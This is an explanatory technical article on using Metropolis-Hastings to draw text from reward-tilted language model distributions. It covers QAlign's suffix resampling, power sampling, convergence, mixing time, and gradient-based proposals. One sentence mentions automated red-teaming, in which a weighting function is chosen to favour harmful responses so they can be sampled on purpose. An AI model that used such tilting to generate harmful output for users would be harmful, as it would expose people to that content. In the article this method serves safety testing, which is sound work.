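# Sampling from a reward-tilted language model with Markov chain Monte Carlo

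## What is the reward-tilted distribution?

Reward tilting is a way to align a language model with human preferences when it is used, without changing its parameters. It draws responses from a distribution in which each response's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The reward comes from a reward model, a second model fitted to predict people's judgements of responses. Developers more commonly use the reward model for training, adjusting the language model's parameters until its responses score well. Sampling directly from the tilted distribution is infeasible for all but very short text, so researchers approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo. These methods start from a response and repeatedly change it at random, under a rule chosen so that the responses follow the tilted distribution in the long run. The best-known of these methods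 is the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm.

Much of the confusion about these samplers comes from treating three claims as one: that such a chain reaches its target in the limit, that it gets close in a practical number of steps, and that people would want responses from the target. A proof of the first does not establish the second, and neither of those establishes the third.

### The base model, the reward and the target

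An autoregressive language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. For a prompt x it computes a probability for every possible first token, draws one, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of a complete response y with tokens y₁, …, y_N is the product of the probabilities along the way:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × … × p(y_N|x, y₁, …, y_{N−1})

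This p is the base model. Drawing a response from it is cheap, and so is computing p(y|x) for a response that already exists. The reward r(y) is a single number for a complete response (it may depend on the prompt too, but the shorter notation is enough here). The tilted target combines the two:

π(y|x) = p(y|x) exp(r(y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of p(y|x) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses y.

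The positive constant β sets the strength of the tilt. A large β leaves π close to the base model, and as β shrinks towards zero, π concentrates on the responses with the highest reward. The normaliser Z makes the probabilities sum to one and takes a different value for each prompt. Only differences in reward matter, because adding the same constant to every reward multiplies Z and every numerator by the same factor.

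With only four possible responses the whole calculation fits in a table. Here β = 1.

| Response | Base probability p | Reward r | exp(r) | p × exp(r) | Target π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.146 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.238 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 | 7.389 | 1.108 | 0.323 |
| D | 0.05 | 3 | 20.086 | 1.004 | 0.293 |

The fifth column sums to Z = 3.428, and dividing each of its entries by Z gives the last column. C is the most probable response under the target even though D has the highest reward, because the base model gives C three times the probability of D. Halving β to 0.5 would raise D's probability to 0.649 and lower A's to 0.016. Doubling β to 2 would make A the most probable response, at 0.307, with D at 0.138.

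Z is also the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the base model, so one could try to estimate it by drawing responses and averaging. But a small sample can miss rare responses that contribute much of Z. In the example, D supplies 29 per cent of Z but appears in only 5 per cent of draws, so a sample of ten misses it about 60 per cent of the time. Among real responses, the highly rewarded ones can be far rarer than D, and nobody can list them all.

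### The objective that the target maximises

The exponential form can look arbitrary. It is the exact solution of an optimisation problem that was in wide use before anyone sampled from language models in this way, and the statement of that problem needs a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of a distribution μ from p is

KL(μ‖p) = Σ μ(y) log(μ(y)/p(y)), with the sum over all responses.

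KL(μ‖p) is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if any response has positive probability under μ but zero probability under p. KL(μ‖p) and KL(p‖μ) generally differ. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Now take any distribution μ over responses and score it by its expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the base model:

J(μ) = E_μ[r] − β KL(μ‖p)

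The definition of π rearranges to r(y) = β log(π(y)/p(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into J makes the terms in log p cancel, which leaves

J(μ) = β log Z − β KL(μ‖π)

The first term does not depend on μ, and the second is zero only when μ equals π. So π is the unique maximiser, its score is β log Z, and any other distribution μ scores exactly β KL(μ‖π) lower. *Metropolis–Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) uses this identity to turn statements about a sampler's closeness to the target into statements about the objective. If μ is the distribution of a sampler's output after some number of steps, β KL(μ‖π) is the gap between its score and the maximum if the sampler stops there.

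In the four-response example, the best possible score is log 3.428 = 1.232. The target achieves it, with an expected reward of 1.763 and a penalty of 0.531. The base model has an expected reward of 0.75 and no penalty, so its score is 0.482 below the best. Always returning D would give the full reward of 3 but a penalty of log 20 = 2.996, for a score of 0.004, which is lower than the base model's.

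That last case illustrates a point from *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022). Reinforcement learning that maximises expected reward alone has a degenerate optimum, with all the probability on the best response, or on several if they tie. The paper stresses that this collapse would occur even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. The KL penalty prevents it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train a model against a reward model, maximises J over the model's parameters, so it has the same target π as a sampler.

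Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, where the base model is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and π is the posterior. Alignment then has two stages, choosing the target distribution and approximating it. Either can fail on its own, because the target may not capture what people prefer or the approximation may be poor. Training and sampling are two ways to do the second stage. Training may be unable to reach π, because there may be no setting of the model's parameters that produces it. Training also has to use one set of parameters for every prompt. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, argue that this reduces accuracy on individual prompts to improve the average, and they propose using computation on one prompt at a time instead. They call π the optimal aligned distribution.

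"Aligned" here means aligned with r, whatever r is. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) writes the same target with a general non-negative function of the complete response in place of exp(r/β). One use in the paper is automated red-teaming, where the function favours harmful responses so that they can be sampled deliberately. Errors in a learned reward also carry over to the target.

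Theorems about Markov chains mostly use the total variation distance instead. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it equals half the sum of |μ(y) − π(y)| over all responses. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no response in common. In the example, the event "the response is A or B" has the largest difference, with probability 0.8 under the base model and 0.384 under the target, so the distance is 0.416. If the distribution of a sampler's output is within 0.05 of the target, then the probability that a response has any given feature, such as an insult or a correct answer, is within 0.05 of what exact sampling would give. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is never more than the square root of half the KL divergence. The total variation distance gives no such upper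 bound on the KL divergence, because a response with a tiny probability under μ and zero probability under π makes KL(μ‖π) infinite but barely changes the total variation distance.

### Why token-by-token sampling fails

The base model draws a response one token at a time, and it would be convenient to draw from π in the same manner, with adjusted token probabilities. Such adjusted probabilities do exist. Suppose the response so far is the prefix s and v is a candidate for the next token. Adding up the target probabilities of all complete responses that begin with s and then v gives

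π(v|x, s) ∝ p(v|x, s) × (the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's continuations of s and v)

Zhao and colleagues prove this for their general target. The first factor is the ordinary next-token probability. The second is hard to compute because it depends on every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with the number of tokens left. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and ten tokens left, there are about 10⁴⁷ continuations, and the reward model would have to score each one.

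To illustrate the formula with the four responses, suppose that A and D begin with one token and B and C with another. The base model gives the first token probability 0.55 and the second 0.45. The average of exp(r) is 2.735 after the first and 4.275 after the second. Multiplying each probability by its average and normalising gives 0.439 and 0.561, which match the sums of the target probabilities in the table. The exponential has to come before the average. The mean reward after the first token is only 0.273, because D is rare there, and exp(0.273) is 1.314. Using the exponential of the mean reward on both branches would give the first token a probability of 0.30 instead of the correct 0.44. Token probabilities computed this way would therefore be wrong even with a perfect predictor of expected reward.

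Dropping the lookahead factor is the approximation that takes the least computation, and Kurennoy and colleagues give a two-token example of its effect. They combine two trained models, with a target proportional to the square root of the product of the models' probabilities for a complete response. Both models give the first token 0 a probability of 3/8 and the first token 1 a probability of 5/8. After a 0, both models give each of two second tokens a probability of 1/2. After a 1, one model gives the two second tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. A decoder that combines next-token probabilities chooses 1 as the first token with probability 5/8, because both models give it that probability. The target also weights each first token by the sum, over the second tokens, of the square root of the product of the models' probabilities. This sum is 1 after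 a 0 and 2√(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6 after a 1. Since 3/8 × 1 and 5/8 × 0.6 are equal, the target gives each first token a probability of 1/2.

This target combines two models, but it can also be written as a reward-tilted distribution. The base is the first model, β is 1, and the reward is half the logarithm of the ratio of the second model's probability to the first's. The factor exp(r) is then 1 on both responses that begin with 0. Of the two responses that begin with 1, it is 1/3 on the one that the first model favours and 3 on the other. The base model's average of exp(r) over those two is 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, the same number as before. Kurennoy and colleagues draw a more general connection. If several models are each the exact tilted optimum for their own reward, with the same base model and the same β, then their weighted product is the tilted target for the weighted sum of the rewards.

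The error in this example is a modest total variation distance of 1/8, and a good estimate of the lookahead factor would remove it. Zhao and colleagues train functions to estimate this factor. Metropolis-Hastings doesn't need the factor, because it compares complete responses and uses their target probabilities only in ratios, where Z cancels.

### The power distribution as a special case

Much of the recent work on Markov chain sampling from language models uses no reward model. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposes sampling from the power distribution, which is proportional to p(y|x)^α with α > 1. This shifts probability toward responses that are already likely under the base model. The motivation is a conjecture that reinforcement learning improves a model's answers mainly by concentrating probability on lines of reasoning that the base model could already produce.

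The power distribution is a tilted target whose reward is the model's own log-probability. Setting

r(y) = β(α − 1) log p(y|x)

gives exp(r/β) = p(y|x)^(α−1), and multiplying by p(y|x) gives p(y|x)^α. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, use this substitution to train a model towards the power distribution with the ordinary KL-penalised objective. The same samplers serve both kinds of target, and *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (2026) sets out the formulas for powered and reward-tilted distributions side by side. The direction of the tilt can be quite different, of course. With α = 2 the four responses of the example would have probabilities 0.685, 0.247, 0.062 and 0.007, so that D all but vanishes.

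Low-temperature sampling resembles power sampling. It raises each next-token probability to the power α and renormalises before drawing the token. Karan and Du show that the two methods have different targets. Under the power distribution, a next token's weight is found by raising the probability of every complete continuation to the power α and then adding the results. Low-temperature sampling adds the probabilities first and raises the sum to the power α. The order matters when one token leads to a single likely continuation and another leads to many unlikely ones.

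Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* that, for any α above 1, the total variation distance between low-temperature sampling and the power distribution can be arbitrarily close to 1, even when responses have only two tokens. To put numbers into their construction, let α be 2, and let the first token be a with probability 1/11 and b with probability 10/11. Only one second token can follow a, while 10,000 equally likely tokens can follow b. Low-temperature sampling reweights each token locally, so it squares the two first-token probabilities, renormalizes them, and chooses a about 1 per cent of the time. The power distribution squares the probabilities of whole responses. The one response that begins with a is 1,000 times as probable as any single response that begins with b, so after squaring it outweighs all 10,000 of them together by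 100 to 1. The power distribution therefore chooses a about 99 per cent of the time.

The missing correction is again a lookahead average. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) show that the exact next-token probability is the low-temperature probability times the base model's average of p^(α−1) over continuations, normalised over the candidate tokens. This is the previous section's formula with the new reward. Low-temperature sampling and power sampling agree only at the last token, where there are no continuations left to average over. Ji and colleagues estimate the average by sampling several continuations from the base model for each of a shortlist of candidate tokens. With M continuations per candidate, the bias in the estimated probabilities shrinks in proportion to 1/M, and the jackknife, a standard statistical correction, improves that to 1/M². They report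 latency more than ten times lower than that of Markov chain sampling.

Talwar and colleagues doubt that such estimates are useful at realistic values of M. The probability of a continuation hundreds of tokens long, raised to the power α − 1, varies by hundreds of nats between continuations. The largest term then makes up almost all of the average, so the method roughly amounts to choosing the candidate that happened to receive the most likely continuation. The objection seems right for strong tilts over long texts, and a rate such as 1/M² does not resolve it, because the rate describes behavior only once M is large. The objection is weaker when r/β varies by only a few units, as in the four-response example.

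Evidence about the power distribution therefore bears on reward tilting in general, but two differences affect how well it generalises. First, the power distribution's reward comes from probabilities the base model already computes and involves no outside judge, as Karan and Du emphasise, whereas a reward model requires a separate evaluation of every candidate. Second, the power distribution's reward accumulates token by token. An unfinished response has its own log-probability, so a sampler can target the power distribution over short prefixes first and then lengthen them in stages. A reward defined only for complete responses has no such intermediate values unless a model is trained to estimate them.

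The most important difference between the power distribution and a tilt by a reward model is probably the scale of the reward. Talwar and colleagues note that the log-probabilities Karan and Du's sampler compares can differ by tens of nats. At α = 4, a gap of 20 nats between two responses changes their relative weight by a factor of e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶. A reward model would change it as much only if its scores for the two differed by 60β. A sampler that performs poorly on the power distribution at α = 4 might therefore still work well on a mild tilt by a reward model. Counterexamples carry over more easily. The one constructed by Zhou and colleagues is itself a reward-tilted target, so no method that reweights tokens without looking ahead can be guaranteed to work for all rewards.

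## How does Metropolis-Hastings draw text from it?

Metropolis-Hastings starts with a complete response and repeatedly proposes replacing the current response with another. The successive responses y₀, y₁, y₂, … form a Markov chain: the distribution of the next response depends only on the current one. Every state is a complete response, so the run can stop after any number of steps and still return one. The prompt x stays fixed, so the formulas below omit it.

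Let P(y → y′) be the probability that a chain at y is at y′ one step later. If the current response has distribution μ, the next response is y′ with probability Σ_y μ(y) P(y → y′). A distribution is stationary if a step of the chain leaves it unchanged. We want a chain whose stationary distribution is π, built using only quantities we can compute. Metropolis and colleagues published such a construction in 1953 for problems in physics, and Hastings extended it in 1970 to proposals that favour one direction over the other.

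### The acceptance rule

From the current response y, each step of the algorithm goes as follows.

1. Draw a candidate y′ from the proposal distribution q(y′|y), which may depend on y.
2. Compute the ratio R = π(y′) q(y|y′) / (π(y) q(y′|y)).
3. Move to y′ with probability min(1, R). Otherwise stay at y, which then counts as the next state too.

The factor π(y′)/π(y) favours candidates that are more probable under the target. The factor q(y|y′)/q(y′|y) corrects for asymmetry in the proposal. If the proposal is more likely to move from y to y′ than from y′ to y, this factor is below 1 and makes acceptance less likely.

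Both target probabilities have the same normaliser Z, which cancels in their ratio:

π(y′)/π(y) = p(y′) exp(r′/β) / (p(y) exp(r/β))

Here r and r′ are the rewards of the current response and the candidate, and the sampler can compute everything on the right-hand side.

To see why the rule works, suppose that the current response already has distribution π. The probability that the chain is at a particular y and then moves to a different y′ is

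π(y) q(y′|y) min(1, R) = min(π(y) q(y′|y), π(y′) q(y|y′))

Swapping y and y′ does not change the right-hand side, so the chain is exactly as likely to be at y′ and move to y. This property is called detailed balance:

π(y) P(y → y′) = π(y′) P(y′ → y)

Summing both sides over all y, including the trivial case y = y′, gives stationarity. The left side becomes the probability that the next response is y′. The right side becomes π(y′), because the probabilities of all the moves from y′, including staying at y′, add up to one.

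In the simplest version every candidate is a new response from the base model, written without regard to the current one. Then q(y′|y) = p(y′) and q(y|y′) = p(y). These cancel the base probabilities in the target ratio, and the acceptance probability becomes

min(1, exp((r′ − r)/β))

The sampler always accepts a candidate whose reward is equal or higher. It accepts a candidate with a lower reward with a probability that falls exponentially with the loss of reward divided by β. The base model's probabilities do not appear in this rule because they already determine how often the base model proposes each response.

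In the earlier example with four responses and β = 1, the sampler accepts every proposal when the chain is at A, whose reward is 0. When the chain is at D, whose reward is 3, it accepts a proposal of A with probability exp(−3) = 0.050. The base model proposes A half the time, so the chain moves from D to A with probability 0.025. It proposes D with probability 0.05, so the chain moves from A to D with that probability. The target probabilities of D and A are 0.293 and 0.146, and the products 0.293 × 0.025 and 0.146 × 0.05 are both 0.0073, as detailed balance requires.

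If the chain starts from a draw of the base model, its distribution changes like this:

| Steps | A | B | C | D | Total variation distance from π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.416 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.353 | 0.239 | 0.091 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 0.242 | 0.343 | 0.290 | 0.126 | 0.201 |
| 5 | 0.176 | 0.286 | 0.340 | 0.198 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.155 | 0.252 | 0.338 | 0.256 | 0.037 |
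| Target | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 0 |

The table describes the distribution over many independent runs. A single run holds one response at a time and can move to a worse one at any step.

### Rewriting the end of a response

Proposing a whole new response at every step discards whatever was good about the current one. *QUEST* (Faria, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced suffix resampling, a proposal that keeps part of it. Its goal was to produce sets of translations that were both good and varied, with an automatic measure of translation quality as the reward. Suffix resampling picks a random position in the current translation, keeps the tokens before it, and has the model generate the rest again.

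QUEST's main target is proportional to exp(r/β) alone, without the base model's probability. In an appendix Faria and colleagues also derive the acceptance rule for the tilted target π, and QAlign, the method of Faria and Smith, is built on that version. QAlign draws its first response from the base model and then repeats three operations:

1. Choose a cut position i uniformly from the |y| token positions of the current response y.
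2. Keep the tokens before position i and let the base model continue from there to an end marker, which gives the candidate y′.
3. Score y′ with the reward model and accept it with probability min(1, exp((r′ − r)/β) · |y|/|y′|).

The length factor |y|/|y′| comes from the choice of the cut. Write s for the tokens before position i, u for the rest of the old response and u′ for the rest of the new one. The probability of choosing this cut and then writing u′ is

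(1/|y|) × p(u′|s)

To go back, the sampler would have to choose the same position in the new response and write u, which has probability

(1/|y′|) × p(u|s)

Both responses begin with s, so p(s) cancels in the ratio of their target probabilities and leaves exp((r′ − r)/β) × p(u′|s)/p(u|s). Putting the three expressions into the Metropolis-Hastings ratio gives

R = exp((r′ − r)/β) × [p(u′|s)/p(u|s)] × [p(u|s)/p(u′|s)] × |y|/|y′|

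The probabilities of the two endings cancel, leaving QAlign's rule. Often several cut positions could turn y into the same y′, because the model may reproduce some of the old tokens before it departs from them. The rule is still correct, since detailed balance holds for each cut position separately and therefore for their sum. The length has to include the end marker. Otherwise, if the model ended the response immediately after the cut, the new response would be too short to contain position i, and the reverse move would be impossible.

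For example, suppose β is 1 and a rewrite lowers the reward by 0.5 and shortens the response from 120 tokens to 100. The reward factor is exp(−0.5) = 0.607 and the length factor is 120/100 = 1.2, so the sampler accepts the rewrite with probability 0.607 × 1.2 = 0.73. The length factor corrects for a difference in how cut positions are chosen. Any given position has probability 1/120 in the old response and 1/100 in the new one, so the reverse move is 1.2 times as likely to choose it as the forward move.

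Without the length factor, the chain would still converge, but detailed balance shows that its stationary distribution would be proportional to |y| π(y) instead of π(y). The probability of a 200-token response relative to a 100-token one would be twice what it should be. This is equivalent to adding an unintended length bonus of β log |y| to the reward.

A suffix proposal generates about half as many tokens as a new response, because a uniformly chosen cut falls on average in the middle. For responses of N tokens, a run that produces T responses, counting the first, generates about (T + 1)N/2 tokens, while T independent responses require TN. But independent responses can be generated in parallel, whereas each step of the chain must wait for the previous one. In QUEST's experiments, 128 steps for each of 2,000 source texts took about six hours on one GPU, while 128 independent translations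 of each took about one hour. Faria and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the large quality model that scored every candidate.

Faria and Smith chose β by trying values on 128 training examples from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, until the sampler accepted about half of its candidates. That rate keeps the chain moving. It gave β = 1 for a reward model specialised in mathematics and β = 0.5 for a general one. But β also defines the target, so this procedure sets the strength of the alignment according to how well the sampler runs. A developer who wanted a stronger tilt would have to tolerate more rejections.

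When the whole run is used, and not only its last response, each rejection has to count as a repeat of the current response. QUEST's pseudocode adds a response to its list only after an acceptance. Faria and Smith also describe QAlign's output as the set of accepted samples, although their formula for choosing a final answer averages over every step. In the four-response example with fresh candidates, the chain spends 29 per cent of its steps at D in the long run, but D would make up only 10 per cent of a list of accepted candidates, because the chain rarely reaches D and then stays there for a long time.

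### Why no token probabilities are needed, and what breaks this

Metropolis-Hastings ordinarily has to evaluate both the target and the proposal, but in QAlign the base model's probabilities cancel. The sampler needs only a model that can continue a given beginning, and the reward and length of each complete response. It doesn't need logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its next-token probabilities. Faria and Smith point out that the method could therefore run on a closed model through an API, though they tested it only on models with public weights. The API would have to continue a partial response exactly from where it was cut, rather than start a new answer.

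The proposal's probabilities cancel only if the target contains the same distribution p that generates the candidates. QUEST's main target has no factor p, so the sampler has to get the proposal's probabilities from the model. The probabilities also don't cancel if another model generates the candidates, or if the same model generates them under a different prompt. Faria and Smith note that one must then track two sets of logits.

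A less visible mismatch comes from the settings of the text generator. Many systems do not sample from a model's probabilities as they are. They may use low-temperature sampling, with a temperature below 1, or top-p sampling, which discards all but the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them for their combined probability to reach a threshold such as 0.9. Call the distribution that the generator really samples from g. If the sampler applies QAlign's formula to candidates from g, the whole derivation goes through with g in place of p. The chain then converges to

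g(y) exp(r(y)/β) / (the sum of the same expression over all responses)

This is a reward tilt of the altered model, and it can be far from π. Suppose each of the four responses is a single token. At temperature 0.5, the generator squares the base probabilities and renormalises them. Tilting the result gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.352, 0.344, 0.234 and 0.071, whereas D has probability 0.293 under the correct target. With top-p sampling at 0.9, the generator keeps only A, B and C, whose probabilities add up to 0.95. It never produces D, so the chain cannot reach the response with the highest reward, however long it runs.

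A sampler with access to token probabilities can correct for a lower temperature. It multiplies the ratio R by

[p(u′|s) g(u|s)] / [g(u′|s) p(u|s)]

which restores π as the target at the price of needing the logits again. No such correction can repair top-p sampling, because a response that the generator never proposes cannot gain probability from an acceptance rule.

Faria and Smith sampled at temperature 1, so temperature did not alter their target. The QUEST experiments drew candidates at temperature 0.8. This does not alter QUEST's main target as long as the ratio uses the probabilities at that temperature. Under the simplified rule, however, the base model would in effect be the model at temperature 0.8. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) applies suffix resampling to text that must obey a formal grammar, such as test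 files for a database program, and lists a top-p of 0.9 among its settings. This kind of truncation can make some valid texts impossible to propose, but the paper's convergence proof requires the generator to give every valid text a positive probability. A user of a closed model may be unable to find out which settings the provider applies.

### The conditions for convergence

Stationarity only means that a chain with distribution π keeps that distribution. Whether a chain that starts from another distribution approaches π depends on two further properties. Nikolov's *Random Walks and Markov Chains* defines them and gives examples of small chains that lack them.

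A chain is irreducible if it can get from every state to every other in some number of steps. A suffix sampler that always kept the first token would not be irreducible, because it could never reach a response that starts with a different token. A chain is aperiodic if, for each state, the numbers of steps after which it can return have no common divisor greater than 1. A chain that could return to a response only after an even number of steps would keep alternating between two groups of responses, so its distribution after t steps would not converge.

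Suffix resampling with a uniform cut makes the chain irreducible and aperiodic. The cut falls on the first token with probability 1/|y|, and the base model can then generate any response to which it gives positive probability. If rewards are finite, the acceptance probability is also positive, so the chain can move from any response to any other in one step. It can also propose its current response and stay there, which makes it aperiodic. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use this argument for their grammar-constrained target, and it carries over to a reward tilt because it requires only that the relevant probabilities be positive. But for a response of 120 tokens, the sampler cuts at the first token only once in 120 steps on average, and it may reject the resulting proposal.

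The target must also be a proper distribution, so Z must be finite. A bounded reward ensures this even when there are infinitely many possible responses. The target must stay fixed too, so the base model, the reward and β cannot change during the run. A reward that varies between calls, such as a score from a judge model that samples its answer, complicates this. If the sampler stores the current response's score and reuses it until the next acceptance, the target is still fixed, but it uses the average of exp(r/β) over the random scores instead of exp(r/β) at the average score. If two responses have the same average score, the one whose scores vary more gets more weight.

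When these conditions hold, the distribution of the chain after t steps approaches π in total variation distance as t grows, from any starting response. For a finite set of states, this is the fundamental theorem of Markov chains, which *A Direct Route to Markov Chain Convergence via Asymptotic Equivalence* (2026) generalises to arbitrary state spaces. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues apply a version for countably many states, which covers responses of unlimited length. They also prove that the total variation distance never rises from one step to the next. Each step redistributes the differences between the current distribution and π, which can cancel positive differences against negative ones but cannot create new ones. Extra steps therefore never make the distribution worse by this measure, though they may barely improve it.

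### Mixing time

The theorem doesn't specify how many steps the chain needs to get close to the target. For a finite set of states, Wu (2015) states that there are constants C > 0 and a between 0 and 1 such that, after n steps from any start, the distance from the target is at most Caⁿ, but the theorem doesn't give the value of either constant. It allows a to be 0.9, in which case the bound halves about every seven steps, or 1 − 10⁻⁹, in which case halving it takes about 700 million steps.

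The smallest transition probability in the chain gives a value of a, and it is positive when every move is possible and the number of states is finite. This value doesn't help for text, because moving to a response that begins with a different token requires generating that response from the start. The smallest transition probability is therefore no larger than the base model's probability for its least likely response. With a limit of several hundred tokens, the resulting number of steps would be astronomically large.

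The quantity of practical interest is the mixing time. For a tolerance ε it is the smallest number of steps t such that, from every starting response, the distribution after t steps is within total variation distance ε of π:

t_mix(ε) = min { t : max over y₀ of TV(Pᵗ(y₀ → ·), π) ≤ ε }

Here TV is the total variation distance and Pᵗ(y₀ → ·) is the distribution of the response after t steps from y₀. Zhou and colleagues use this measure to compare ways of choosing the cut.

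In the four-response example with fresh candidates, the mixing time for ε = 0.05 is 15 steps. This is the number of steps needed from the slowest start, so a practical run may need fewer. The slowest start is D, the response with the highest reward. A chain at D stays there with probability 0.88 at each step, although the other three responses together have 71 per cent of the probability under the target. A chain that starts from a draw of the base model, as QAlign does, comes within the same distance of the target in 9 steps.

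Karan and Du warn that with a poor starting point or a poor proposal, the sampler can need exponentially many steps, and that the risk is greater in high-dimensional spaces, such as long sequences of tokens. Even a very simple target can require too many steps. Suppose that one response has a base probability of one in a million and a reward high enough to give it half of the target's probability, while all other responses share one lower reward. A sampler that draws each candidate independently from the base model meets every condition of the theorem. Yet after 1,000 steps from an ordinary response, it has had only about one chance in a thousand of proposing the high-reward response, and its output distribution is still at a distance of almost 0.5 from the target.

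## Which proposals can the sampler use?

A Metropolis-Hastings chain converges to π with almost any proposal, but the proposal largely determines how fast. Researchers have tried proposals ranging from changing a single token to generating a whole new response.

| What changes | What the sampler needs | Ratio R for the tilted target |
|---|---|---|
| One token | p(y) for complete responses and a distribution over edits | π(y′)/π(y) × (probability of undoing the edit / probability of making it) |
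| Several tokens, at a fixed length | Gradients of log p and of the reward | The same, with one gradient at y and another at y′ |
| Everything after a cut | A model that can continue a given text | exp((r′ − r)/β) × (probability of the cut in y′ / probability of the cut in y) |
| The whole response | A model that can write a response | exp((r′ − r)/β) |

Every row also requires the reward of each candidate. The last two assume that the base model itself writes the new text.

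### Editing one token at a time

CGMH, which Miao and colleagues introduced in 2018, was an early sampler of this kind. They designed it for tasks such as writing a sentence that contains given keywords. At each step, it picks a position in the sentence and replaces, inserts or deletes a word there.

An insertion shows how the ratio works when the length changes. Suppose y has n tokens. The sampler chooses to insert with probability a, picks one of the n + 1 gaps, and draws a new token v from some distribution g(v|context). To undo this, it would have to choose deletion, with probability b, and then pick v from the n + 1 tokens of the new response. The factors 1/(n + 1) cancel, which leaves

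R = π(y′)/π(y) × b / (a × g(v|context))

Computing π(y′) takes one pass of the base model over the edited text, because every token after the edit now follows a different prefix.

If g picks a token at random from the vocabulary, the replacement will almost always spoil the sentence. Ideally, g would be the target's exact distribution for the position being edited, given all the other tokens. The sampler would then accept every replacement. This special case of Metropolis-Hastings is called Gibbs sampling. With an autoregressive model, though, computing this distribution requires scoring the full text once for every token in the vocabulary, perhaps 50,000 times per edit.

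Masked language models such as BERT offer a substitute that takes little compute. They learn to predict a hidden token from the text on both sides, so one pass gives a probability for every possible replacement. A sampler that repeatedly redraws tokens from these predictions still needs the acceptance step, because the model learns each prediction separately and there may be no distribution over whole sentences that has all of them as its conditionals.

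The problem appears even with two tokens, each either a or b. When the model predicts the left token, it copies the right one with probability 0.9. When it predicts the right token, it gives each letter probability 0.5, regardless of the left one. No joint distribution fits both rules, because the first makes the tokens dependent and the second makes them independent. If the sampler alternates between the positions, the tokens match 90 per cent of the time after a left update and 50 per cent after a right update. If it picks the position at random, they match 70 per cent of the time. The chain does settle down, but to a distribution that depends on the update schedule and was not chosen as a target.

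Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022) dealt with this by using the masked model's predictions only as proposals. They defined an explicit score for complete sentences and added a Metropolis-Hastings acceptance step. If m(v|rest) is the masked model's probability for token v given the others, the ratio for replacing v by v′ is

R = π(y′)/π(y) × m(v|rest)/m(v′|rest)

One pass with the position hidden gives both values of m. *Mix and Match*, published the same year, used such proposals for a target that multiplies several scores, such as one for fluency and one for a desired attribute. A reward-tilted target is also a product. The later samplers QUEST and QAlign instead resample suffixes, which suits autoregressive models and lets the length vary.

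### Following the gradient

A gradient can suggest changes at many positions at once. To use one, researchers write the target as exp(−U) up to normalisation, where U is the energy. For a reward tilt,

U(y) = −log p(y) − r(y)/β

A language model represents each token by a vector, its embedding, and both log p and a neural reward model are differentiable functions of these vectors. The gradient ∇U therefore shows which small changes to the embeddings would lower the energy. Langevin dynamics, a standard sampler for continuous distributions, takes a small step against the gradient and adds Gaussian noise. But for text, the resulting vector is usually not the embedding of any token.

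*Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2024) showed that three ways around this all produce samplers that do not converge to their stated targets.

- COLD (2022) runs Langevin dynamics over the whole continuous space. It samples from a density proportional to exp(−U) at all vectors, including the vast majority that correspond to no text. That density can have little to do with the distribution over actual tokens. If its integral is infinite, the chain can drift away without limit.
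- MuCoLa (2022) takes a Langevin step and then moves to the nearest embeddings. It uses only the gradients at real tokens, which do not determine the energy differences between them.
- Structured Voronoi sampling, or SVS (2023), divides the space into one cell per token, each containing the points closest to that token's embedding. It assumes that all cells have the same volume under a Gaussian measure, which is unrealistic for real language models.

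An example with two tokens, whose embeddings are −1 and +1, shows MuCoLa's problem. Suppose the energy has zero slope at both points but is far lower at +1. The target then heavily favours +1, but MuCoLa visits the two tokens equally often because, with no gradient at either point, it moves by noise alone.

Du and colleagues also checked these claims on a toy language model with two tokens, whose distribution they could compute exactly. COLD's limiting distribution was far from the target. MuCoLa's came fairly close for some step sizes but was exact for none. SVS was correct, but only because the toy model's symmetry makes the cells equal.

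The obvious repair is to add an acceptance step to MuCoLa. This fails because the ratio needs the probability that a noisy step ends up nearest to a particular sequence of embeddings, a high-dimensional integral that nobody can compute in practice. Du and colleagues instead assign a probability directly to each real sequence. Write x and x′ for the embeddings of the current response and the candidate, and h for the step size. Their proposal is

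q(x′|x) ∝ exp(−½ ∇U(x)·(x′ − x) − D(x, x′)/(2h))

The first term is a linear estimate of how much the energy would fall. The second penalises distant candidates, for which the linear estimate is unreliable. D is a sum of powers of the coordinate differences. With squared differences, a few coordinates of GPT-2's embeddings dominated the sum and the acceptance rate was low, so Du and colleagues allowed other powers. They call the method p-NCG, where p is the power, not the base model.

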